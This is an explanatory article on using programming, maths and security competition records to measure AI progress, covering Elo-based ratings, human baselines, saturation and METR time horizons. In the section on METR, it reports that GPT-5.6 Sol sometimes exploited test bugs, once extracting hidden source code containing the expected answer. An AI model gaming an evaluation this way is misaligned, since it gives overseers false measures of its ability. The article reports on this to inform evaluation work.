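# Using human competition results to measure AI progress

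## What competition records contain and how AI progress is read from them

Programming contests, hacking competitions, mathematics olympiads and puzzle websites set hard problems and publish how well or how quickly each person did. Some of these records go back decades. Researchers and forecasters use them as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. They either give an AI system the contestants' problems and see where it would have placed, or look only at the human results for signs that contestants have gained better tools.

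Either use depends on what the organisers chose to write down, and this differs a good deal from one competition to the next.

### What the organisers record

Codeforces is the largest website for competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs that must give correct answers within strict limits on time and memory. A round lasts about two hours and has about five problems. A server compiles each submission, runs it against hidden test cases and returns a verdict at once, and a public leaderboard updates throughout the round (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *FAIR*).

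From the final placings Codeforces computes a rating, a number of the Elo type (the system chess players use) that states a contestant's strength relative to the other contestants in the pool. If contestant *i* has rating *rᵢ* and contestant *j* has rating *rⱼ*, the chance that *i* finishes ahead is

```
P(i ahead of j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) / 400))
```

On Codeforces, a contestant rated 200 points above another has about a 0.75 chance of finishing ahead, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 0.9. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, posted by the site's founder as MikeMirzayanov (2015), explains how the site uses these chances to update ratings. It adds up every opponent's chance of finishing ahead of a contestant, then adds one to get the contestant's expected place. Before one round in 2015, the user "tourist", rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and "Petr", rated 3029,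 about 10.7. Contestants who beat their expected place gain points. A correction then keeps the sum of all rating changes close to zero or slightly below it, to prevent inflation.

Ratings are good for comparing people in one pool at one time, but nearly useless for seeing whether the whole pool has improved. If every contestant became twice as fast overnight, the placings would stay the same, and so would the ratings.

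Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that take both insight and a computer program to solve. The answer to each is a single number. By its own count, the site has 150,267 members who have solved at least 25 problems. For years it published solve times. A solve time is the time from a problem's publication, or from a contest's start, to a correct submission. A problem's first-solve time is the solve time of its fastest solver. For problem 909, the standings kept by CLIST, a site that collects contest results, give a first-solve time of 1 hour 1 minute. The fifth solver's time was 4 hours 12 minutes, the fiftieth's was more than three days, and the hundredth's was over six weeks. Solve times include any time before a person started on the problem, so a long one can mean that the problem took them a long time or that they started late.

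Hack The Box runs capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), security competitions in which competitors solve challenges to find code words, called flags, and submit them for points. The company also releases "machines", deliberately vulnerable computers for its members to break into. Each machine has a user flag, for gaining initial access, and a root flag, for gaining full control. The first person to solve a new machine or challenge gets "first blood". In the company's seasonal league, an Easy machine is worth 20 points for the user flag and 25 for the root flag, plus 5 for first blood on either. A machine in the top difficulty tier, Insane, is worth 50 and 55, with a first-blood bonus of 7.

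Advent of Code is a set of small programming puzzles that Eric Wastl publishes daily each December. Each day has two parts, each worth a star. A global leaderboard, which Wastl has since withdrawn, listed the first hundred people to finish. On 2 December 2022 the fastest user had both stars after 2 minutes 38 seconds, according to Advent of Code (2022). The first person to get a star earned 100 points, the second 99, and so on down to 1. The winner of the Advent of Code (2024) leaderboard finished with 3,025 points. Points depended only on the order of finishing, so the daily times are more useful. Wastl warns that solving puzzles fast takes many extra skills and a lot of practice, and that the resulting code often looks nothing like good professional work.

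The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world mathematics championship for school students. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Markers give each written proof 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. The IMO records scores but not solve times. About half the contestants get medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the medal cutoffs depend on how well that year's contestants do. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the 2026 cutoffs as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. The gold cutoff in 2025 was 35.

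The IMO is a proctored contest, meaning that it is supervised to keep out AI tools and outside help, and it forbids calculators and other electronic aids in the exam. The big onsite programming contests are proctored too. Pan and colleagues report that organisers of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a university team event, search participants at the door and run the contest on a local network with no internet. Codeforces rounds, Project Euler and Advent of Code are unproctored, and people take part from home on their own machines.

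### Why forecasters want this data

Competition records go back further than most tests written for AI systems, which are at most a few years old. The official table in the IMO's *Results* begins in 1959, with 52 contestants from seven countries, and Project Euler published its first problem in October 2001.

Competitions also keep releasing new problems. Project Euler (2026) lists problems 1021, 1022 and 1023 for release on successive Sundays in November and December 2026. An old problem and its solution may be in a language model's training text, but a model cannot have memorised a problem published after it was trained. Pan and colleagues cite Huang and others, who found that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems published after 2022, which suggests it had memorised older ones.

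Competitions also give researchers free results from skilled people who have good reason to work quickly. Many contestants train for years, and technology firms recruit medallists. A researcher would struggle to pay a few hundred people of that standard to sit a test, and might still be unsure how hard they tried.

Marking is mostly automatic, since a flag, a number or a program either passes or fails. The IMO is the exception because people have to read the proofs. With automatic marking, competitions can handle a very large number of submissions. Pan and colleagues downloaded the logs of 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025 and got 64 million submissions.

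### Two inferences

The direct inference compares an AI system's result with a human result, called the baseline, such as a median, a medal line or the mean of the fastest five. The choice of baseline strongly affects the conclusion. At the 2026 IMO, a system with 16 points, the medal cutoff, would have matched roughly the middle of the field, since about half the contestants win medals. Matching the gold line, which about one contestant in twelve reaches, would have taken 29 points. Each country picks up to six students, so even the middle of the field is far above an ordinary good student.

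The choice of human baseline matters even more with solve times. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared 3,840 AI attempts on 50 problems with the geometric mean of the five fastest human times on each problem. They ignored slower times because late starts could have inflated them. Applying their rule to problem 909 gives a baseline of about 2 hours 35 minutes. Using the first-solve time would give one hour, and using the median of the hundred listed times would give more than three days. An AI system that solves the problem could be said to match human performance on a task of any of these lengths, the longest of which is about eighty times the shortest.

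AI systems and humans also have to work under the same conditions for their scores to be comparable. In 2024 a Google system reached a silver-medal score at the IMO by solving four of the six problems, but it took two to three days, while the students had nine hours in total. AI systems reached gold-level scores in 2025. In July 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks for their systems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more leading models, and all four scored 42 out of 42.

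This is saturation, which means AI scores are so near a test's maximum that the test no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. The six systems may well differ in mathematical ability, but the exam cannot rank them, and a better system next year could not score higher.

The indirect inference needs no AI system, because it treats a change in the human results as a sign that contestants have better tools. *The Death of the CTF* (Security Boulevard, 2026), for instance, attributes much of a long fall in first-solve times on Hack The Box to AI. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses six years of data from a Carnegie Mellon security competition for learners, where the median time to a first solve of a hard challenge was five minutes in 2026. It concludes that people can now get the right answer without building the skill.

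Solving times could capture how ordinary competitors use AI in practice, with whatever tools they have. They also have no ceiling like that of IMO scores, because times can keep falling after every problem has become solvable.

But the two inferences require opposite conditions. The direct one requires human results achieved without AI. If the fastest five on Project Euler used AI tools, the recorded times are shorter than those people would have managed alone, and comparing an AI system with them understates its performance relative to humans. The indirect one works only if some competitors used AI. Using a single leaderboard for both purposes therefore means making contradictory assumptions about whether its human results involved AI.

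### An accounting identity for solve times

The indirect inference runs from an effect (times fell) to one of its possible causes (AI helped). It helps to write the causes out:

```
log(recorded solve time) = problem difficulty
                           − competitor skill
                           − participation effect
                           − help from AI
                           + noise
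```

We take logarithms because these causes act as multipliers. A tool that halves the time needed to solve a problem lowers the logarithm of that time by the same amount whether the problem takes ten minutes or ten hours.

*Problem difficulty* is the log of the time that a fixed reference competitor would need, working alone and unaided. Organisers write new problems every time, so difficulty can change from year to year without anyone intending it. At the IMO, contestants won 27.6% of the available points in 2021 and 48.4% in 2022, and the gold boundary rose from 24 to 34. Both contests were supervised, had about 600 contestants and took place before the release of ChatGPT. The rise is too large to be explained by a change in students' ability over one year, so the 2022 paper must have been easier for them.

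*Competitor skill* is how much faster the actual competitor is than the reference one. It covers talent, practice, scripts and libraries prepared in advance, and anything learned from an AI tutor between contests. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 43% of 207 contestants used language models in daily training at least occasionally. So AI can shorten solve times even in a proctored hall by improving competitors' skill, and the help-from-AI term will not include that effect.

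The *participation effect* is the drop in the fastest time that comes from more people competing, without any increase in skill. It affects first-solve times and other records of the fastest few competitors, but not the time of one named person.

*Help from AI* is the time that a tool saves during the contest itself. Good proctoring sets it to zero.

The rest is *noise*, such as luck, a server fault or a late start. Advent of Code puzzles unlock at midnight US Eastern time, which is 5 a.m. in London, and a strong competitor who sleeps through the release misses the top places.

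If the first-solve time on a site's monthly problem fell 40%, from 100 minutes last year to 60 minutes this year, any one of the four causes could explain the drop.

| Cause | What turns 100 minutes into 60 |
|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | The setter chose a problem that takes everyone 40% less time |
| Competitor skill | Everyone practised, and now works 1.67 times as fast |
| Participation effect | The field grew from 300 people to 500 |
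| Help from AI | The winner gave a chatbot the parts that used to take 40 minutes |

In each row, one term changes by 0.51, because the natural logarithm of 0.6 is −0.51. The participation row needs an assumption about how solve times are distributed. The simplest is that each person has the same constant chance of finishing in any given minute and takes 500 hours on average, counting the days before they start. The expected fastest time is then the average divided by the number of people, which is 100 minutes with 300 people and 60 minutes with 500. Solve times in real competitions don't fit this assumption exactly, so the effect of participation can be weaker or stronger.

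The four causes can also each contribute to the fall. If each cuts the time by 12%, together they cut it by 40%, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.60. Crediting the whole fall to AI would then overstate its contribution about fourfold on the log scale.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports solve times from the company's yearly competition between corporate security teams. The median recorded solve came 1,564 minutes after the start in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026, a fall of 37% and then 15%. The company treats AI as a leading accelerator, but it also says that the challenge mix, the competitors, their preparation and their tools all changed, and that the data cannot isolate a single cause. It calls the mix of difficulty comparable across the years in one place but warns in another that the mix changed.

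In 2026, the company counted 93 AI accounts registered by teams, which submitted 4.2% of the flags. Even if all those flags came early, removing them would move the median only to about the 52nd percentile of solves, a small change compared with the 47% fall over two years. Declared agents therefore cannot have directly caused much of the fall. The count of agent accounts does not show how much help the human accounts had from chatbots and coding tools.

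With only a series of recorded times, the identity is one equation with four unknowns, and a longer series adds unknowns as fast as it adds data. Solving it requires information from outside the series. In November 2025, Hack The Box registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams for the same 36 challenges in the same 72 hours. This provides some of that information by holding difficulty fixed, but it doesn't establish whether the two groups were equally skilled.

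## Scoring AI against human contestants until the scale runs out

Researchers usually have an AI system solve a contest's problems after the contest is over, rather than entering it live, and work out where it would have finished. On Codeforces, they can then convert that place into a rating. An AI system's reported rating, such as 2,700, therefore depends partly on arithmetic and partly on choices about how to run the system.

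### From a place to a rating

The researchers pick rounds that took place after the system's training data ends. The system writes programs for each problem, and the researchers test them, either by submitting them to Codeforces or by running them on their own machines, and then calculate a contest score. As Zheng, Dong and colleagues explain in *When Elo Lies* (2026), a contestant's place on Codeforces depends on how many problems they solved, with penalties for the time taken and for wrong submissions before the right one. The system's score gives it a place in the official standings, say place *m* among *n* humans with known ratings.

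Its rating is the number *r* that makes its expected place equal to *m*:

```
m = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i) / 400))      (sum over the n humans)
```

Each term in the sum is the chance, under the Elo model, that the human with rating *rᵢ* finishes ahead of the system. The right-hand side always falls as *r* rises, so a computer can find *r* by trial and error, though no formula gives it directly.

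Suppose five people enter a contest and the system finishes third. The table shows three guesses at its rating.

| Human's rating | Chance of beating a system rated 1,600 | ... rated 1,823 | ... rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1,900 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 1,700 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 1,500 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1,200 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected place (sum plus one) | 3.91 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

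A system rated 1,600 would expect to come about fourth, and one rated 2,000 would expect to do better than third. The rating that matches third place is about 1,823. If the system had come second, its rating would have been about 2,102, so one place changes the rating by about 280 points in this tiny field. One place makes far less difference in the middle of a real round with thousands of entrants.

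If the system comes first, the equation has no solution, because the sum is always above zero and so the expected place is always worse than first, however high the rating. Zheng and colleagues print the equation without the 1, which gives even a winner a finite rating (2,102 in this example). The two versions give nearly the same rating to a system that places in the middle of a large field, but different ratings to one at the top.

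One contest is a noisy measure, so researchers combine several. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) averages ratings over 51 rounds. One of its models earned a rating above 2,600 in one round and below 1,000 in another, where it solved none of the problems in eight attempts at each.

A system can also be rated without placing it in a contest's standings. After a contest, Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating *d*, chosen so that a contestant rated *d* had a 50% chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) finds the rating *r* that best fits the system's record of solved and failed problems. Under the Elo model, the system's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + 10^((d − r)/400)). The calculation also uses a prior, a bell curve of plausible ratings fixed in advance. This method needs no assumption about how fast the system worked.

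### Attempts and time

Ranking an AI system among human contestants assumes that they competed under comparable conditions. A human works on one problem at a time, while an AI system can attempt all of them at once and finish sooner if it runs on more computers. Someone also has to decide how many attempts the system gets.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) estimated that DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average over ten Codeforces contests, with ten submissions allowed per problem and simulated submission times. Its average would have been the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalties and the top 77.2% with the largest. In one contest, the same programs could have placed anywhere from slightly above the middle (top 43.6%) to nearly last (top 95.7%), depending on the time penalties.

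CodeElo, a benchmark that sends AI-written programs to the Codeforces judge, allows eight attempts and applies no time penalty. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) allows ten attempts. For each problem the system solves, it gives the system the median score of the humans who solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI chose this scoring method to reduce the advantage of a system that can think in parallel, and says its model would have received a higher rating if scored on its real speed.

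Zheng and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using five models and recent Codeforces contests. Submitting the same programs with the correct one first, instead of after all the failures, raised one model's rating by 394 points in one contest. On the Elo scale, a player rated that far above an opponent is expected to win about nine times in ten. The choice of contest mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 2,070 in Division 2 contests and 948 in Division 4, which is meant for beginners. Running the same model again on the same problems moved its mean rating by up to 349 points.

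These effects are as large as many of the gaps companies report between one model and the next. DeepSeek's R1 had a rating of 2,029 in its first release and 1,530 in a later report on the same version. A difference of a few hundred points between two AI systems therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

### From chess programs to full marks

Forecasters used competition results to measure progress well before language models could compete. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from faster hardware. Go programs had improved by about one stone, the game's unit of handicap, each year. SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, improved by 5–15% a year in competitions. They improved much faster on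 lists of problems that people compiled afterwards. Grace trusts the competitions more, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how the programs will do.

Each of those programs performed a single task. AlphaCode, a language model, had an estimated Codeforces rating of 1,238 in 2022. In a paper three years later, OpenAI reported ratings of 1,673 for its o1 model and 2,724 for an early version of o1's successor, o3. That rating would have put o3 among the top 200 active contestants in the world, though the very best humans still solved more problems.

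AI scores have risen in the same way at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, gives partial credit and allows 50 submissions per problem. In 2024, OpenAI entered a specialised system under the contestants' conditions, and it scored 213 points, close to the median contestant. An o3 model later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, describes a system that attempted the 2026 problems outside the official ranking. It ran during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time and submission limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points, against 498.27 for the best human.

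An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest finals. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, as Chen reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A year later, several systems got full marks.

Codeforces ratings have kept rising too. In February 2026 the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) repeated Google's figure of 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which could not run code during the test. *Solvita* (2026) follows CodeElo's method and reports ratings of 3,000 or more for language models working inside a loop of AI agents. The same models reached 2,700 to 2,850 without the loop, so the higher ratings measure the models and the loop together. Judging by their numbering, the 12 rounds in that test date from mid-2024.

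A test from November 2026 used a much newer problem. Five days after a top-division Codeforces round, editors writing for the Chinese portal NetEase gave the round's hardest solved problem to three AI models with no internet access. Of 519 contestants, only the winner, rated 3,659, had solved it. According to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 minutes 31 seconds and Gemini 4 Neon in 15 minutes 32 seconds. Both programs passed all the checks the editors ran on their own machines. The editors had switched off Claude Opus 5.5's tools, so it returned a command for testing its idea, and it gave no solution.

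The winner's solve time was 109 minutes 52 seconds, nearly nine times GPT-6.2 Astra's. But contestants had seven problems to solve, while the models had one. The winner finished the problem's easier version after about 70 minutes, then spent 39 minutes on the hard version. Compared with those 39 minutes, the model was about three times as fast.

### What full marks show, and what they leave out

A perfect score sets a lower bound on a system's ability but no upper bound. A system that scores 42 points at the IMO can solve problems at least as hard as that year's six when run in the same way.

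The Elo formula shows why tests stop being informative well before every system gets full marks. On problems of difficulty 2,500, a system rated 3,500 would fail about one in 320, and a system rated 3,900 about one in 3,200. Both would normally get full marks in a six-problem contest, and a researcher would need hundreds of such problems to tell them apart. On problems of difficulty 3,500, the weaker system would solve half and the stronger nine in ten, so a dozen problems might be enough.

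Methods for calculating a rating also fail when a system gets full marks. A system that always comes first has no finite rating under the expected-place equation. Under *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s method, if a system solves every problem, a higher assumed rating always fits the data better. Only the researchers' prior, a bell curve, keeps the estimate finite, so the estimate reflects that curve more than the system's ability.

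People who rank AI models move to harder tests. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, now lists several competition-based tests as "legacy". They include the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

High scores can also hide unreliability. OpenAI's paper gives the results of 1,162 attempts by o3 on each contest problem. On one problem of difficulty 2,300, only six attempts were correct. The paper still counts the problem as solved, because a scoring model picked ten programs to submit and one of them passed. This is fair by the rules, since human contestants may also try several times. But someone who asked o3 for a single answer would have got a wrong one 99% of the time. A contest result can therefore be close to a system's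 best performance and far above its typical performance.

The same data show that a single rating describes an AI system poorly. o3 was rated 2,724, and a human with that rating should solve about 98% of problems of difficulty 2,000 and about 2% of problems of difficulty 3,400. But o3 solved one problem of difficulty 3,400 and failed one of difficulty 2,000, on which only one of its 1,162 attempts was correct. Difficulty ratings reflect what humans find hard. Humans with the same rating have fairly predictable strengths because most of them learned the subject in much the same order, but an AI system with that rating may have quite different ones.

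### Has progress sped up?

A saturated test can't show whether progress is getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead looked at four measures that cover a wide range of models:

- Epoch's own general index of AI capabilities
- the logarithm of the time horizon, which is the human solve time of problems on which a system succeeds half the time
- an index that puts results from several mathematics tests on one scale
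- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on results not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more result to the fit and repeated this. Its main criterion was the error over the next six months. It then checked whether leaving out single results, or short blocks of them, would have changed which curve predicted best.

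For the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data better than a single line. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, are trained to work through a long series of steps before answering. Performance jumped once when they arrived, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular forecast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

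Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the units. Grace points out that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. Steady exponential growth would have looked like acceleration if Epoch had measured the time horizon in plain minutes. Epoch took the logarithm instead, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and acceleration means growth faster than exponential.

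Epoch notes that the three measures on which it found progress accelerating are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. AI companies can train their models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Most competition problems can be checked this way, so competition results are likely to overstate how fast AI is improving at work that is harder to check.

### Which humans to compare with

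The same AI model can score below or above the gold line at an olympiad, depending on how researchers run it. On the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold line was 438.3 points, Ficek and colleagues' general-purpose large model scored 304 with one submission per problem. It scored 502 with 50 submissions and feedback on the scores after every ten.

Test conditions also affect the results of *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), which tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks. Human contestants averaged 37 to 38 points out of 100 on each. The model averaged 67 on one task and 25 on another, and beat the human average on only one of the three. It submitted one program each time and got no feedback, while the contestants could submit repeatedly and keep their best result on each part of a task. The model also scored lower on newer tasks, perhaps because solutions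 to the older ones had been online for longer when it was trained. The study is a reasonable measure of what a user gets from one request, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can beat the contestants under their own rules.

An AI's ranking also depends on which humans it is compared with. AlphaCode finished ahead of about 46% of the entrants in an average contest, yet its rating was higher than that of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest that strong contestants compete more often, which makes the field in any one contest stronger than the wider pool of competitors. Both groups include only people who chose to enter programming contests, so neither percentage measures where AlphaCode stood among programmers in general.

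The median contestant's score is a fairly stable baseline because no single person can change it much. A medal line is similarly stable, though it shifts when the problems get harder. A champion's score is less stable because it is one person's result, and that person may have had an unusually good or bad day. In the 2026 IOI comparison, the claim that AI beat the best human depends on a single score of 498.27. The system's 174-point margin over the gold line is much firmer evidence of its strength.

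Scoring is also difficult on the hardest problems, because few contestants solve them, and these are now the only problems that separate the best systems. In the November Codeforces round, the winner was the only contestant to solve one of the problems, and made one wrong submission first. Under OpenAI's method, an AI system that solved it on the first attempt should get the median score of the humans who did the same, but no human did.

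Contestants have a strong incentive to get the best total score, so they may leave a hard problem until last or skip it. In one round, only one of 519 contestants solved a particular problem, but only 11 submitted anything for it. Some of the others might have solved it with two hours to spend on it alone.

### Ratings are relative

Even with a well-chosen baseline, ratings stay the same when the whole pool improves together. Suppose the five contestants in the earlier example all improve by the equivalent of 100 points. An unchanged AI system would lose to them more often, and on average its placings would give it a rating of about 1,723 instead of 1,823. Someone looking only at the ratings would conclude that the humans had stood still and the AI had got worse.

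The improvement could come from better training or from AI tools. Codeforces has banned AI tools in rated contests since September 2024, but according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), it can't verify that contestants comply. If most contestants used the same assistant and gained equally from it, their ratings would barely change, but any AI system tested against them would face stronger competition.

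Published percentiles may already reflect shifts of this kind. AlphaCode's rating of 1,238 was above 72% of recently active users in 2022. OpenAI's paper gives o1-preview a slightly higher rating, 1,258, but a lower percentile, the 62nd. The two papers may count active users differently, and the mix of people on the site also changes, so this is not good evidence that contestants became more skilled. But it does mean that similar ratings from 2022 and 2025 may not represent the same ability.

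The SAT competitions that Grace studied avoid this problem because their organisers reuse problems. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, and found that the times fell by 35% on average over two years. This measures absolute progress, though the organisers changed the hardware for the last competition, which may explain a little of the improvement. Human contests can't reuse problems because contestants would remember them or look up the solutions.

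## Human solve times as a ruler for AI

A Codeforces rating depends on who else competes, so it shifts when the other contestants get better. Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty in hours of human work. They find how long each problem takes skilled people, then find the solve time at which an AI system starts to fail more often than it succeeds. This time is the system's time horizon, or h50.

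The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

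The method needs a human completion time for each task and a record of whether the AI system succeeded. METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people usually attempt each task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded. The AI system then attempts each task six times.

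METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

```
p = σ(β (log h − log t)),      where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here *p* is the system's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

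This is the Elo formula in different units, with the logarithm of the horizon replacing the system's rating and the logarithm of the human time replacing the problem's difficulty rating. Codeforces bases a problem's difficulty rating on which contestants solved it, while here difficulty is based on the measured time people took to solve it.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, has a fitted horizon of 4.28 hours on Project Euler problems. It reaches 80% success at 1.35 hours, which makes *β* about 1.2. The whole curve follows from those two numbers:

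| Human time for the problem | GPT-5.4's fitted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 85% |
| 1 hour 21 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 27% |

Each doubling of the human time cuts the odds of success by a little more than half.

### METR's trend and its shortage of hard tasks

On METR's tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about twelve hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that was much too conservative.

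METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for its whole series, and about 131 days for models released since 2023. An older set of tasks gave 165 days for the same recent period, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

METR is running out of tasks that the best systems fail. METR (2026) reported that even its expanded set was nearly saturated by February 2026. Estimating the 50% point precisely from a fitted curve requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and few of METR's tasks are long enough. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

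Cheating is another problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited bugs in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures robust. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that AI systems' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

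The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in the human times included. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

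If every human time is too short by the same factor, every time horizon is too short by that factor, and the doubling time is unaffected. The doubling time is wrong only if the factor differs between short and long tasks. This could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

### Project Euler as a test set

Project Euler's published solve times can replace the times METR collects from hired professionals. Holmes and Schmitt used problems 943 to 992, which the site released between May 2025 and April 2026. Their AI results came from MathArena, a project that runs language models on recent mathematics competitions. The 3,840 attempts cover 26 configurations. Each configuration is a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons, sometimes run inside a program that makes it plan, retry or check its work. Holmes and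 Schmitt left one configuration out of their fits because it had attempted only problems that the other models had failed.

A person can keep submitting answers to Project Euler until one is right. Most of the AI configurations could run code up to 200 times per attempt but had to give a single final answer without being told whether it was correct. This makes the AI results look somewhat worse than they would under the human rules.

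The human baseline is again the geometric mean of the five fastest times, some of which AI tools may have shortened.

### Do machines scale worse than people?

Holmes and Schmitt wanted to test an idea that the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed at a workshop in September 2025. Suppose a trained mathematician needs *f(n)* steps on average to find a proof of length *n*, and an AI system needs *g(n)*. Gowers conjectured that *g* grows much faster than *f*. If he is right, an AI system could be far quicker than any person on short proofs and still fall behind on long ones.

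To see why this might happen, imagine a proof as a string of *N* letters from an alphabet of size *A*. Blind search has about *A^N* strings to check. A searcher with good judgement can rule out most of them in advance, which leaves about *A^(pN)*, where a smaller *p* means better judgement. If people have the value *p_human* and machines *p_machine*, then

```
t_human   = A^(p_human · N)
t_machine = A^(p_machine · N) = t_human^(p_machine / p_human)
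```

The more general form that Holmes and Schmitt tested is

```
t_machine = a · t_human^b
```

The constant *a* reflects the machine's raw speed, and the exponent *b* reflects how steeply its work increases as problems get harder. Gowers's conjecture implies that *b* is above 1. If *b* were 2, a problem that takes people ten times as long would take the machine a hundred times as much work.

They measured the model's work in tokens, the short chunks of text it produces one at a time. For each problem, they divided the tokens from all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of correct answers. Counting only successful attempts would have made a model that guesses an approach early and is occasionally lucky look more efficient than it is. It would also have left out much of the work, since the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

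The exponent was below 1 in 20 of the 25 fits, meaning that the models' token use grew more slowly than human solve time. All five exceptions were models running inside a larger solving program, and only one of those had a 90% interval entirely above 1. For GPT-5.4 the exponent was 0.644, so a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the model about 4.4 times as many tokens.

One of several reasons not to read this as a refutation of Gowers is that the fit includes only problems that a model solved in at least half its attempts. Some such limit is needed, because a problem that a model never solves would have an infinite cost. But the limit also removes the problems on which Gowers's conjecture predicts that the machine's search will blow up. GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.51 with a 75% filter to 0.75 with a 25% filter, which lets in harder problems. However, the exponent stayed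 below 1 in every version that Holmes and Schmitt tried, and the 50% filter removed only three of the model's 50 problems.

Project Euler problems also require both mathematical thinking and programming, and AI systems program very fast. Holmes and Schmitt imagine a person who thinks for 30 minutes and then programs for two hours, and a model that thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in less than half the time, although it was slower at the mathematics. If harder problems need more programming, *b* can be below 1 even if machines scale worse than people at the mathematics.

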